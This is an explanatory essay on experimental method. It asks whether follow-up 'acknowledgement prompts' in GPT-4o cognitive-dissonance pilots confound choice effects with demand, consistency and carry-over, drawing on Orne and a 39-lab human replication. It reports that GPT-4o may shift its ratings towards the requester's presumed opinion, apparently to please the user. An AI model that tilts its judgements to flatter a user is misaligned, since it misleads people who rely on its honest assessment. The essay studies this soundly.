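# Asking a language model to acknowledge its own earlier output: does the question change the answers that follow?

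## What an acknowledgement prompt is and how it could change later answers

Researchers who study language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often borrow their experiments from psychology. They give the model a task, then ask it a question and treat the answer as a measurement. A few of these experiments add another question between the task and the measured one. For example, after a model writes an essay praising a politician, the researcher thanks it and asks whether it would agree that it freely chose to write the essay. The model agrees. The researcher then asks how good a leader the politician is, on a scale from 1 to 7.

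An acknowledgement prompt is a follow-up message, sent after a task and before the measurement, that asks the model to confirm something about what it just did. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) used such a prompt in five small pilot studies with GPT-4o, OpenAI's chat model of 2024. They wanted to make the model's choice, or its lack of choice, more prominent when the model answered the later question. But a question that opens with "Would you agree" also hints at the answer the researcher would like, and perhaps at the rating too. If the rating then changes, the number alone does not show whether the choice or the hint changed it.

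### Induced compliance, and what choice has to do with it

The pilots follow a procedure that psychologists call induced compliance, in which an experimenter leads a subject to argue for a position and then measures the subject's attitude. The procedure goes back to Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), who asked in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* what happens to a private opinion when someone has to say or do something contrary to it. Their subjects did a dull task and then told the next person that it was enjoyable. Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the experiment for simulated participants in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*. In their version, the task is to turn 48 pegs a quarter turn each, with one hand, over and over for half an hour. Other experimenters replaced the spoken lie with an essay, and researchers later adapted the essay version for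 language models.

Choice matters because it affects whether something other than a person's opinion could explain what they did. Lehr and colleagues give the example of someone who opposes single-payer healthcare, a system in which one public body pays for everyone's care. If an employer orders this person to endorse the policy, the order explains the endorsement and the person's opinion need not change. If the person volunteers, the endorsement conflicts with their opinion and there is no order to explain it. Of the two, the opinion is easier to change.

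Psychologists disagree about what happens inside the person at that point. On the theory of cognitive dissonance, the clash produces discomfort, and a change of attitude relieves it. Self-consistency theory restricts the discomfort to acts that threaten the person's picture of themselves as moral or competent. Self-perception theory does without discomfort altogether: people read their own attitudes off their own behaviour, much as an onlooker would, and behaviour under orders is poor evidence of an attitude. As Matyas and colleagues point out, the three accounts often predict the same behaviour in the standard experiments. So a model whose ratings moved more after a "chosen" essay would not thereby resemble one theory over another. What the accounts share is the prediction about choice. Sleegers et al. (2024), in *When replication fails*, state it for dissonance theory: people who write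 against their own view under high choice should change their attitude more than people who do so under low choice. (Whether people really behave this way has become doubtful since a large replication, which the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes, found attitudes changing with or without choice.)

An experimenter can't leave the choice fully open, because the design needs essays on both sides. The usual solution is to offer a choice but press for one option. In their main experiment, Lehr and colleagues told GPT-4o that it could freely choose which type of essay to write about Vladimir Putin, but that they already had a few of one type and needed more of the other. In the no-choice condition, they told it that it must write the type they named, and added that they insisted. This difference in wording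 is the manipulation, which is what the experimenter deliberately varies. The difference is small, since in both conditions the researcher makes clear which essay is wanted and the model nearly always writes it. Mahzarin Banaji, a co-author, remarked in the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are* (2025) that a machine should not care which of the two wordings it got.

With a manipulation this slight, a researcher may well want to know whether it registered. A question that tests this, such as "How free did you feel to refuse, on a scale from 1 to 9?", is called a manipulation check. An acknowledgement prompt resembles a manipulation check, but it proposes the answer and asks for agreement. Its purpose is to strengthen the manipulation rather than test it, so it has to come before the rating.

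### Demand characteristics

The hypnosis researcher Martin Orne called such hints demand characteristics. He argued that people in a laboratory try to work out what the experiment is for and tend to behave in a way that would make it succeed. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) defined demand characteristics as "the totality of cues which convey an experimental hypothesis to the subject". These cues include rumours about the study, the experimenter's manner, the look of the room and the procedure itself. Orne observed that if people take a test twice with some treatment in between, even the dullest student realises that the second score should differ from the first.

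The sequence of an essay, a question about free choice, and then a rating of the person the essay was about is a cue of the same sort. A reader can see that the three belong together without being told the hypothesis.

Orne proposed that behaviour in an experiment depends on both the variables the experimenter means to study and the demand characteristics, which are the cues to the experiment's purpose as the subject perceives them. The demand effect is the part of a change in answers that comes from the subject responding to these cues. It can go in either direction. Orne suspected that cues work best when they convey the purpose without being obvious, and that a subject who becomes fully aware of what the experimenter expects may "lean over backwards to be honest" and err the other way.

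Orne also saw that follow-up questions carry their own demands. His example comes from Solomon Asch's group pressure experiments, in which the other people in the room are actors who give wrong answers. The experimenter is tempted to ask afterwards, "You didn't realize that the other fellows were confederates, did you?" The subject says "no", and both are content to accept that answer. An acknowledgement prompt is leading in the same way, except that it invites a "yes". It can also do more damage, because it comes before the rating and can distort the rating itself, whereas Orne's experimenter asks after the data are collected, when a leading question can distort only the check.

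### What the model has to go on

A sentence in the middle of a conversation could affect a number given at the end, and that effect is easier to trace in a language model than in a person. A chat model writes its reply piece by piece, computing each piece from all the text before it, both the user's and its own. This text is called the context window. The model's internal settings stay the same during the conversation, and unless the product has a separate memory feature switched on, only the transcript links one turn to the next.

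The model computes its rating from the request (including its wording about choice), the essay, the acknowledgement prompt, the model's short reply to that prompt, and whatever introduces the rating. The version of the experiment without the prompt leaves out both the researcher's question and the model's "yes", so any effect of the prompt on the rating comes through one or both of them.

The "yes" has no privileged place among these items. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, stress that all text in the context window influences the output, whoever wrote it. They repeated the first GPT-4o study with a twist: in some conversations the model wrote the essay about Putin, and in others the user's message supplied it. The ratings followed the direction of the essay either way. A chat transcript does carry labels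 that mark who wrote what, and a model can make use of them, but a label is more text to condition on. It is not a memory of having written something. (Lehr and colleagues, in their *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), dispute what the result implies for their own claims and offer new data.)

The same property lets researchers undo a question. Lehr and colleagues had four rating questions about Putin and did not want the answer to one to affect the next. After the model answered the first, they went back, replaced it with the second and had the model answer from the same point in the conversation. Each alternative continuation of the conversation is called a branch, and questions in other branches cannot influence it because it does not contain their text.

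In at least one setting, a few inserted questions and answers can alter a later judgement. The simulated participants of Matyas and colleagues run on Gemma 2, a Google model, and reach each decision through a chain of questions that the model poses and answers in text. In one chain, the model answers what attitudes and beliefs the participant holds in the present situation, whether any of them conflict, and how the participant might resolve the conflict. Each answer joins the context for the next step. The simulated participants changed their attitudes in all three of the classic experiments that the researchers tried with these chains, while the model without a chain changed its attitude in none. This is good evidence that a model's answers to intermediate questions can produce a shift that would otherwise be absent. It is weaker evidence about acknowledgement prompts, because a single question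 with a ten-word reply is a much smaller intervention, and because the researchers wrote the chains to embody the psychological theories and adjusted the scenes by hand until the effects were stable.

### Four routes from the prompt to the rating

Cummins and colleagues argue that every effect in a language model is an effect of the context window, so contrasting "the context window" with a more psychological explanation confuses two levels of description. They are right, but the four routes below can still be distinguished, because each is a claim about which feature of the added text causes the effect. To test such a claim, researchers can change that feature, leave the others alone, and see whether the rating changes.

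The predictions concern the essay gap, which is the mean rating after a favourable essay minus the mean rating after an unfavourable one. They assume that the acknowledgement prompt describes a favourable essay as "highly positive" and an unfavourable one as highly negative, and that in the no-choice condition it asks the model to agree that it had no choice.

**Salience of the choice.** The prompt could affect the rating by reminding GPT-4o of the choice, which is the route Lehr and colleagues had in mind. The choice is offered in the opening message, about 600 words of essay follow, and the prompt mentions the choice again just before the rating. If GPT-4o's ratings depend on choice in something like the way human ratings do, the reminder should widen the essay gap under choice. Under no choice, it should narrow the gap, because a reminder of the order provides an excuse for the essay.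 That narrowing may be slight, since the researcher's insistence on an essay is already obvious from the opening message. This route requires that the ratings already depend on choice, and it implies that any reminder should work, including a plain statement that calls for no reply.

**Consistency with the model's own acknowledgement.** Here the model's reply matters more than the question. Under choice, the transcript now contains the model's agreement that it freely chose to praise the politician, and a low rating would fit poorly with that. In written text, speakers more often stay consistent than say one thing and soon afterwards imply the opposite, so a program that predicts text should also tend to stay consistent, which would widen the gap. Under no choice, the model has agreed that the essay was not its own idea. That doesn't commit it to any view of the politician, so the gap should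 stay the same or narrow.

This route's most distinctive prediction concerns conversations where the model declines to agree. In one pilot, GPT-4o often denied having had a choice when the opening message had offered one. If the model's reply produces the effect, the gap should be smaller in those conversations than in the ones where it said "yes", even though the researcher's question is the same in both. Such a difference would only be suggestive, since whatever led the model to deny the choice might also have lowered the rating.

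The added text may change the ratings because it gives evidence about the person asking and what they want. It supports two inferences, which lead to different predictions.

An acknowledgement prompt could change later ratings by drawing attention to the requester's apparent opinion of the politician. Someone who asks for a favourable essay probably likes its subject, and a question about how positive the essay was strengthens that impression. If the model's ratings lean towards the requester's presumed opinion, the gap between ratings after favourable and unfavourable essays widens, whether or not the model was given a choice of essay. Lehr and colleagues thought that GPT-4o inferred the requester's opinion, especially after an order rather than an offer of choice, since an order to praise Putin looks more like the requester's own opinion. If so, a prompt that recalls the order could widen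 the gap more under no choice than under choice, the opposite of what they hoped.

The model could also infer the hypothesis. Textbooks often describe dissonance experiments, so these descriptions are presumably common in training data too. An essay followed by a question about free choice and a request for an attitude resembles such an experiment closely enough that a model could continue it as the textbook does, with more attitude change after a free choice and less after an order. The gap would then widen under choice and narrow under no choice. If the cue is too obvious, Orne's warning applies, and the ratings might move back towards the middle.

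An acknowledgement prompt could change later answers through **carry-over**, the influence of the tone or content of earlier text, whoever wrote it. Steven Lehr, the lead author, told the Harvard Gazette that the simple version of this makes sense, because given how these models predict the next word, positivity towards Putin in the context window should lead to more positivity later. An acknowledgement prompt that contains "highly positive" next to the politician's name adds more positive text to the context window. The same words appear whether or not the model had a choice, so carry-over should widen the gap by about the same amount in both conditions.

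The words "highly positive" may not have "about the same" effect in both conditions. In the main experiment, the no-choice instruction asks for a "pro-Putin" essay, then for the case that Putin is a good leader, then for a "positive" essay. The choice message mentions good and bad leaders evenly and favours one side only in its remark about which essays are in short supply. If each further positive phrase adds less than the one before, "highly positive" will have more effect after the choice message than after the no-choice instruction. The gap would then grow more under choice, which would look like a salience effect even though freedom of choice had played no part. The phrase "freely chose" may also have associations of its own.

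| Route | Essay gap under choice | Essay gap under no choice | Difference between the two conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience of the choice | wider | narrower or unchanged | grows |
| Consistency with own "yes" | wider | narrower or unchanged | grows |
| Guess at the hypothesis | wider | narrower or unchanged | grows |
| Guess at the requester's opinion | wider | wider, perhaps by more | unchanged or shrinks |
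| Carry-over of tone | wider | wider by a similar amount | roughly unchanged |

The central difficulty with acknowledgement prompts is that the first three rows of the table are identical. Running the study with and without the prompt can show whether any widening of the gap is general or specific to choice. It can't show whether the model's ratings respond to a more vivid choice or follow the expected pattern of a dissonance experiment. The only finding that would count against all three accounts is that the prompt leaves the difference between the conditions unchanged or shrinks it.

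### Three formulas and an invented example

Naming the cells makes the verbal predictions exact. A cell is one combination of conditions, and M is the mean rating in a cell.

Essay gap under choice: G(choice) = M(favourable, choice) − M(unfavourable, choice), and likewise for G(no choice).

Choice interaction: I = G(choice) − G(no choice).

Prompt effect: P = I(with prompt) − I(without prompt).

Here is a set of invented means on the 7-point scale.

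| | Favourable essay | Unfavourable essay | Essay gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without prompt, choice | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Without prompt, no choice | 4.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| With prompt, choice | 5.4 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| With prompt, no choice | 4.9 | 3.1 | 1.8 |

Without the prompt, the choice interaction is 2.0 − 1.6 = 0.4. With it, the interaction is 2.6 − 1.8 = 0.8, so the prompt effect is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Equivalently, the prompt widened the gap by 0.6 under choice and by 0.2 under no choice, a difference of 0.4. If carry-over adds equally to both conditions and nothing else affects the no-choice gap, carry-over accounts for 0.2 of the widening in each condition. The remaining 0.4 under choice would then be due to salience, the model's own "yes", the guess at the hypothesis, or some combination of these.

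A prompt effect of zero doesn't mean that the prompt did nothing. If the prompt had widened both gaps by 0.6, the ratings would have changed considerably, but the prompt effect would still be zero. By design, the formulas also exclude changes that are the same in every condition. If the prompt makes the model rate the politician slightly higher in every condition, the gaps and the prompt effect stay the same. We also can't tell from a gap which side's ratings changed. That requires a neutral comparison, such as the essay about the normal distribution (the bell curve) that Lehr and colleagues used as a control.

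Their main experiment provides a check on the arithmetic, but only for the choice interaction, because it used no acknowledgement prompt. Under choice, the mean standardised rating of Putin was 1.241 after a favourable essay and −1.081 after an unfavourable one, a gap of 2.322. Under no choice, the means were 0.846 and −0.913, a gap of 1.759. The difference between the gaps is 0.563, which matches the interaction in their regression.

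Researchers often report Cohen's d, which divides the difference in means by the spread of answers within the cells, instead of the difference itself. This can mislead here, because a prompt that made the model's answers more uniform without changing any mean would raise d and look like a stronger effect.

Measuring the prompt effect precisely also takes many conversations, because it is calculated by adding and subtracting eight means, each with its own sampling error. If every cell holds n independent conversations and the ratings within a cell have standard deviation s, the standard error is s√(2/n) for an essay gap, s√(4/n) for a choice interaction, and s√(8/n) for a prompt effect. With s at 0.5 and n at 20, the standard error of the prompt effect is about 0.32, so the invented effect of 0.4 would be hard to tell from chance. For that effect to equal two standard errors, each cell needs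 50 conversations, or 400 in all. A choice interaction that is significant when the prompt is present but not when it is absent does not establish a prompt effect, because two interactions can differ very little and still fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

### Demand without a wish to please

The concept of demand seems to imply a motive. Orne's subjects wanted the study to work, and Lehr and colleagues write of GPT-4o inflating its ratings "presumably to please the user". A reader who doubts that a language model wants anything might conclude that the concept doesn't apply to one.

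The conclusion doesn't follow, because the definition of a demand effect doesn't include a motive. A researcher can keep the task, the essay and the offer of choice the same and vary only the cues about what the researcher expects. If the ratings shift in the direction the cues suggest, there is a demand effect, and its size is the size of the shift. This test doesn't require a view about the model's inner life. A text predictor could show the effect simply because people in its training data often give the answer the other person seems to want.

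Orne had reasons to define it this way for people too. Extensive interviews convinced him that the response to demand characteristics "is not merely conscious compliance", and that playing the good subject happens largely outside awareness. In one of his studies, whether subjects had perceived the hypothesis was a better predictor of their performance than their own account of what they had done. If people's reports of their motives are a poor guide to demand, a study of models loses little by doing without such reports.

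Saying that the prompt made the choice salient to GPT-4o means that the rating depends on the text's record of a choice, and depends on it more when that record appears nearby. It need not mean that the model felt free. Lehr and colleagues similarly describe their results as a whole as mimicry of human characteristics, not as evidence of consciousness.

Demand, carry-over and salience are easier to define than to separate. A cue about what the user expects also has a tone, which can carry over into later answers. Lehr and colleagues mention that if a user calls Putin an underrated leader and later asks for an evaluation, GPT-4o gives a more positive one. They treat this as demand, and it may be, but the remark also puts praise of Putin in the context window, which is enough for carry-over. A researcher could separate the two by setting them against each other, for example with a message that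 praises the politician and adds that low ratings are expected. Demand and salience are harder to separate, because asking about free choice makes the choice more prominent and also reveals that the researcher is interested in it.

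## What experiments on people show about checks and demand

Psychologists have studied how reminders of choice and hints about the expected answer affect people, mostly in separate experiments. They stressed the choice before people wrote the essay, and if they asked about it, they did so after people had rated their attitudes. The results give some idea of the effects of reminders and hints, but they also cast doubt on whether choice affects people's attitudes at all.

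### How far people go along with an experimenter

Orne came to demand characteristics through hypnosis. He wanted to know whether a hypnotist has more control over people than an ordinary experimenter, so he needed a task that people who weren't hypnotized would refuse or soon give up. In one attempt, he gave subjects a stack of some 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do on each, and told them to continue until the experimenter came back. They were still working when the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. In another version, subjects took a card after each sheet, and every card told them to tear the finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next. They also did this for several hours. When asked about it later, they said it must have been a test of endurance or something similar.

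These trials had three or four people in each group and tested obedience to an open instruction. If an acknowledgement prompt works through demand, it does so through an unspoken hint. Orne and Karl Scheibe tested hints of this sort. Researchers had reported various effects of sensory deprivation, and Orne suspected that some of them came from the careful medical screening, the alarming release forms and the "panic button" for getting out. He and Scheibe put people in a well-lit room for four hours with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich. One group had all the trappings of a deprivation study, including a red panic button. The other group, ten people, had no button and were told they were control subjects. Neither group experienced any sensory deprivation, but 13 of the 14 measures differed between the groups in the direction Orne had predicted. Six of the differences were significant,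 though at the lenient 10 per cent level.

In this experiment, the people with the panic button had reason to expect strange effects and the controls had reason to expect none, so the difference between the groups combines two demand effects. In most experiments the cues are largely the same in every condition, so subtracting one mean from another removes much of their influence. An acknowledgement prompt is closer to the panic button experiment, because it describes the model as having chosen freely in one condition and as having had no choice in the other.

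Simply asking subjects at the end of an experiment what they guessed about its purpose works badly, according to Orne, because of what he called a "pact of ignorance". The subjects know that their data become useless if they admit to having seen through the study, and the experimenter doesn't want to lose the data either. Orne recommended starting with an open question about what the experiment was for and refusing to accept "I don't know". Most students then turn out to have a definite hypothesis, but they may have got it from their own behaviour. A woman who notices that she has rated a dull task kindly may conclude that this was the point of the study, in which case the rating led to her guess rather than the other way round.

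To get round this, Orne suggested describing the procedure to other people from the same population, showing them the materials and asking them to answer as if they had been through it. If their answers match those of the real subjects, demand could account for the result. His hypnosis studies used a stricter version, in which people who could not be hypnotised pretended to be, in front of an experimenter who did not know who was pretending. The pretenders fooled even well-trained hypnotists. Orne cautioned that pretenders show how much a subject could do with the cues alone, and that the real subjects may not have used those cues.

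### Choice in the early experiments

Festinger and Carlsmith varied how much they paid subjects to lie, rather than how much choice subjects had, because twenty dollars is a better reason to lie than one dollar. They never asked subjects how free they felt. The experimenter, acting embarrassed, hired each paid subject to tell the lie in place of an absent assistant. Afterwards, an interviewer who did not know what anyone had earned asked how enjoyable the tasks were, on a scale from −5 to +5. The mean rating was +1.35 among the twenty people paid one dollar, −0.05 among the twenty paid twenty dollars, and −0.45 among twenty others who had told no lie.

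Festinger and Carlsmith tried to limit demand. The subjects believed that the interview was part of the department's survey of experiments, and the interviewer left any question about suspicions until the end. But on the way to the interview, the experimenter told every subject that he hoped they had enjoyed the tasks and that most people found them quite interesting. This leading remark came between the task and the measurement, where an acknowledgement prompt also goes. Festinger and Carlsmith included it on purpose, to help anyone who wanted to persuade himself that the tasks had been enjoyable.

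The remark can't explain the result by itself, because all three groups heard it and the people who had told no lie still rated the tasks slightly below neutral. But it may have raised the one-dollar ratings more than the others, which was roughly its purpose. Festinger and Carlsmith ran only the half of the design described above that includes the prompt, so their data can't show how large the difference would have been without the remark.

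They also discarded 11 of their 71 subjects, seven from the one-dollar condition and four from the twenty-dollar condition. Some had been suspicious, some had refused the job, and two had told the next person the truth. One would expect these people to resist changing their opinion, so dropping more of them from the one-dollar group probably raised its mean.

Later experiments varied choice directly. *Decision freedom as a determinant of the role of incentive magnitude* (Linder, Cooper and Jones, 1967) reported two experiments. When people knew the pay while they could still refuse, low pay changed their attitudes more than high pay, as dissonance theory predicts. When they learned of the pay only after committing themselves, high pay changed their attitudes more. In an experiment Calder reported in *Attitude change and attitude attribution*, 108 women told a waiting subject that a dull task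 was interesting. The dissonance effect appeared only if the lie had unpleasant consequences and the woman could choose whether to tell it.

By the early 1970s the role of choice looked settled, but the evidence came from very small groups. Linder and his co-authors had ten or eleven people per condition. Sleegers et al. collected 104 earlier induced-compliance studies that used essays and varied choice. These studies averaged 16.66 people per condition, and none had a preregistered plan. With 17 people in each of two groups, a difference has to reach about 0.7 standard deviations to be significant at the usual level. If journals mostly print significant results, the effects published from such small studies will be large even where the true effect is small or absent.

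### The replication in 39 laboratories

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tried to settle the matter with the large replication mentioned earlier, *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, for which they recruited 4,898 students in 19 countries. They modelled the procedure on a 1983 experiment with ten people per condition, which had produced a very large effect of 2.40 standard deviations. Most of the students first answered a survey that included a question about raising tuition fees, which nearly all of them opposed. A week or more later, they came to a laboratory and, after an unrelated task, read that a university committee was considering a substantial increase and needed arguments in favour.

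In the low-choice condition, the experimenter simply told the student to begin. In the high-choice condition, the experimenter said that taking part was voluntary and "completely up to you", and waited for the student to agree aloud. The student then signed and dated a form stating that they understood the task, knew the committee would use the arguments, and would receive the same compensation with or without writing them. A third group went through the high-choice procedure but wrote about other topics that future committees might look into.

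Everyone then rated the fee increase. The researchers waited until after this rating to ask, "How free did you feel to decline to write the essay?" They then asked about participants' feelings during the writing.

| Mean answer | For the increase, high choice | For the increase, low choice | Other topics, high choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the increase (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change since the earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
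| Felt freedom to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Felt conflicted (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

The choice wording raised students' sense of freedom by about two points (0.77 standard deviations) but had no detectable effect on their attitudes, where the difference was −0.03 standard deviations (95 per cent interval −0.10 to 0.04). Writing in favour of the increase made students somewhat more favourable to it than writing about something else did, by 0.26 standard deviations, with or without the choice wording. The result was much the same when Vaidis and colleagues left out students who had not followed the essay instructions, and they found no significant variation between laboratories.

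In the main experiment of Lehr and colleagues, both the essay and the choice affected GPT-4o's answers. This makes it harder to use people as a standard for the model. If a prompt strengthens the choice effect in GPT-4o, the model's answers come to resemble the textbook account of people more than what people did in the largest study of the question.

The signed form is the closest thing in these experiments to an acknowledgement prompt. It was also meant to reinforce the choice manipulation, and it asked students to agree explicitly to a statement about their own situation. Together with the spoken agreement and the reminder, it did not change attitudes. However, the students signed it before writing anything, so they had no finished essay to acknowledge.

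### Arguments about the missing choice effect

One objection is that the low-choice students were not in a low-choice condition. Sleegers et al. report that Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones pointed out that these students' mean of 4.44 is close to the middle of the scale. People who feel moderately free might also experience dissonance, and then both groups would change their attitudes. The objection is reasonable, and felt freedom was higher than in most earlier studies. But nine earlier studies had reported even more felt freedom in their low-choice groups, and the researchers who ran them still read the results as support for the theory. The theory also doesn't state how unfree a person has to feel before the effect disappears.

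Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the data by how much freedom the students reported, rather than by the condition they had been in. Among those who had argued for the fee increase, attitudes moved towards the essay's position only if the student reported high freedom. The researchers concluded that the perception of choice matters after all, and that the laboratory procedure may no longer control it well. People now sign consent forms that stress their freedom, and they often agree to browser cookies outside the laboratory.

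However, the experimenters did not assign how free each student felt. Sleegers et al. give the example of someone strongly against higher fees, who is less likely to change their mind and may also feel more constrained when writing in favour. Low freedom and little change would then go together without either causing the other. Sleegers et al. also note that among the students who wrote about other topics, those who felt freer were less favourable to the increase, which dissonance theory doesn't explain.

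Another possibility is that the students' ratings of the fee increase shaped their reports of freedom, since they gave the ratings first. A student who had just given a fairly kind rating may have looked back on the essay as something they could have refused, while one who had just given the lowest rating may have felt that they must have been pushed into writing it. The reanalysis can't distinguish this from the reverse, because both would produce the same correlation.

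The replication has also revived an older dispute about how the essay affects people. Self-perception theory, which Daryl Bem proposed in the 1960s, explains the effect without discomfort. Students who argued for the increase felt more uncomfortable and more conflicted, and Vaidis and colleagues take this as evidence against Bem's theory. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because among the students who had argued for the increase under high choice, the more conflicted ones ended up less favourable to it, whereas relief from discomfort should have made them more favourable. Bem's theory makes the same prediction about choice as dissonance theory, so the absence of a choice effect is a problem for both. Vaidis and colleagues say they can't rule out a simpler explanation, that people who spend five minutes thinking of arguments for something find some of them convincing.

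### When to ask how free someone felt

A manipulation check can cause problems whether it goes before or after the attitude measure. If the check comes first, it may alter the attitude through salience, consistency or a guess at the hypothesis, which are three of the routes open to an acknowledgement prompt. This can happen even though the question is neutral and the student may answer "1". If the check comes last, it cannot affect the attitude rating, but the rating may influence the answer to the check.

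Vaidis and colleagues protected the attitude measure from the influence of the check, which is sensible when the study is about attitudes. An experimenter who wants to keep each question from affecting the answer to the other can ask them of separate groups. The experimenter can then tell whether the manipulation made people feel freer on average, but not whether the people who felt free were the ones who changed their minds.

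The replication offers some evidence on how much an earlier question matters, because some of the students had not answered the survey about fees before they came to the laboratory. Vaidis and colleagues found no sign that the differences between conditions depended on having answered it. However, the estimates are uncertain by about 0.3 scale points either way, and the effect of the essay was only 0.46 points, so they cannot rule out a moderate influence. The survey also came more than two weeks before the essay on average, and the fee question was one of several, so the result is weak evidence about a pointed question asked a moment before the rating.

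Experiments on choice blindness more closely resemble asking someone to accept a description of their own act. The experimenter asks people which of two faces they find more attractive, then sometimes uses a card trick to swap the chosen face for the other. People notice no more than a third of the swaps. When they see the same pairs again, they choose the face they had originally rejected more often than before, and they rate it as more attractive. In these experiments a false record of a choice affects later preferences, but those preferences are weaker to begin with than a student's view of higher fees.

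### Putting limits on a demand effect

As Orne insisted, an experimenter can't remove all the cues from a study, because people will look for a purpose whatever the experimenter does. But the experimenter can run the study with an explicit hint, such as "we expect people who receive these instructions to give higher ratings", and again with the opposite hint. The difference between the two sets of answers shows how sensitive they are to cues.

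The same data put limits on the effect of the manipulation. Suppose the explicit hints are at least as strong as whatever cues the study already contains, and that people who respond to a hint move in the direction it suggests. Then the mean that a group would give without any demand lies somewhere between its two hinted means. For the difference between a high-choice and a low-choice group, this gives

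Lowest possible effect = M(high choice, hint down) − M(low choice, hint up)

Highest possible effect = M(high choice, hint up) − M(low choice, hint down)

where M is again the mean rating. Here is an invented example.

| | Hint: higher ratings | No hint | Hint: lower ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| High choice | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Low choice | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

Without hints, the effect of choice appears to be 3.0 − 2.6 = 0.4. The limits are 2.9 − 2.7 = 0.2 and 3.2 − 2.4 = 0.8, so demand could account for half of the observed effect but not all. If the lower limit had been below zero, the experimenter could not have ruled out that choice did nothing.

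Both assumptions can fail. A mild hint may be weaker than the cues already in the procedure, which makes the limits too narrow. A blatant hint avoids this but pushes the answers so far that the limits become too wide to be useful. If some people "lean over backwards", as Orne feared, the hint meant to raise their ratings lowers them, and the true value may lie outside the limits. An experimenter can check for this by seeing whether the unhinted mean falls between the hinted means, though a group with equal numbers of compliant and contrary people would pass that test.

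The replication also allows a rough estimate of demand effects, even though it contained no deliberate hints. Any demand effect from the choice wording is part of the difference in attitudes between the high-choice and low-choice groups, which was close to zero. Unless a real effect and a demand effect happened to cancel out, both were tiny. The essay is a more obvious cue, since a student who has just written in favour of higher fees may think the researcher wants a favourable rating. That demand effect is part of the difference of 0.26 standard deviations between the essay groups, so it can't be much larger than that unless something else lowered the ratings.

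For a cue to change an answer, the person has to notice it, be willing to go along with it and be able to do so. These conditions help explain why the cues mattered so much more in the panic-button study. The students had firm views on fees, with a mean of about 1.6 out of 9 in the first survey. They also believed that the committee would act on what they wrote, so going along could have cost them money. The people in the quiet room had no settled view of how four hours alone should feel, and nothing to lose by feeling strange. Orne's controls also knew that they were controls, while each student saw only one version of the instructions and could not know that other students had less choice.

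In the replication, the instructions shifted students' answers to the check on felt freedom by 0.77 standard deviations, while the same students' answers about fees barely changed. Some of the shift in felt freedom must be real, because a student who has heard "it's completely up to you" is in fact freer to leave. Some of it may be students repeating what the experimenter said. Either way, a manipulation can pass its check by a wide margin and still have no effect on the outcome the researcher cares about.

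The size of a demand effect therefore depends heavily on the question, so a figure from one kind of study is a poor guide to another. GPT-4o's rating of Vladimir Putin might resemble a student's view of fees if training has given the model a stable answer, or a visitor's report on a quiet room if it has not.

### What changes when the subject can be rerun

Some of these difficulties arise because a person can't go back to the moment before a question and answer a different one. With a language model, a researcher can ask about freedom in one branch of the conversation and about the politician in another, and so doesn't have to choose between asking early and asking late. The researcher can also give a survey before the essay and then start a fresh conversation, where the model, unlike a person, won't remember having answered it.

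Rerunning also helps with the argument over the reanalysis. Each student in the replication gave one answer about freedom and one about fees, and stable differences between people could have produced the link between the two. With a model, the researcher can sample both answers many times from the same transcript and see how much they vary. Comparisons between transcripts are still correlational, because an essay that leads the model to report more freedom may differ from the others in ways that also affect the rating.

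The pact of ignorance is also much weaker with a model. A researcher can ask the model what it thinks the experiment is about in a branch used only for that question, so no data are lost whatever it answers. The answer may still be inaccurate. The model may produce a hypothesis because the question calls for one, just as Orne's students may have worked theirs out from their own behaviour.

Other precautions have no equivalent for models. Vaidis and colleagues encouraged the laboratories to recruit first-year students, who were less likely to know about cognitive dissonance, and excluded 411 people whom independent raters judged to have seen through the study. A researcher can't recruit a version of GPT-4o trained on less psychology. A large sample also means something different for a model. The 3,822 students in the main analysis were different people, so their average is evidence about students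 in general. The same number of conversations with GPT-4o would give a very precise estimate for one model and one set of prompts, but wouldn't show whether another model or a different wording of the question would give the same result.

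## The GPT-4o pilot studies that used an acknowledgement prompt

Before their main experiments, Lehr and colleagues ran twelve small pilot studies with GPT-4o, all described in a supplement, including the unsuccessful ones. Pilots 5 to 9 used an acknowledgement prompt. Pilot 12 used it in one branch of each conversation and left it out of another. The main experiments did not use the prompt, so these six pilots are the only published evidence of how it affected GPT-4o's ratings.

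The researchers changed their procedure from one pilot to the next, as is usual in pilot studies. A difference in results between two pilots can therefore have several causes, and interpreting it mostly means separating them.

### Mixed results without the prompt

The first three pilots were about Putin. In each conversation, GPT-4o wrote a favourable essay about him, an unfavourable one, or a control essay about the normal distribution, with or without a choice. Each of the six cells had 50 conversations. The researchers typed messages into the ChatGPT website and asked one question per pilot, on a scale from 1 to 7. Subtracting the published cell means gives the following gaps and interactions.

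| Pilot | Question | Conversations per cell | Essay gap, choice | Essay gap, no choice | Choice interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Putin, overall leadership | 50 | 3.04 | 2.36 | 0.68 |
| 2 | Putin, visionary or short-sighted | 50 | 1.08 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 3 | Putin, leadership style | 50 | 3.26 | 3.14 | 0.12 |
| 4 | Xi Jinping, overall leadership | 20 | 2.35 | 2.175 | 0.175 |

Pilots 1 and 2 surprised the researchers, who had expected the essay to affect the ratings and the choice to make no difference. In Pilot 1 the interaction came entirely from the unfavourable essays. The mean rating after an unfavourable essay was 2.10 under choice and 2.88 under no choice, while the mean after a favourable essay was slightly lower under choice (5.14 against 5.24). Most of the interaction in Pilot 2 also came from the unfavourable essays.

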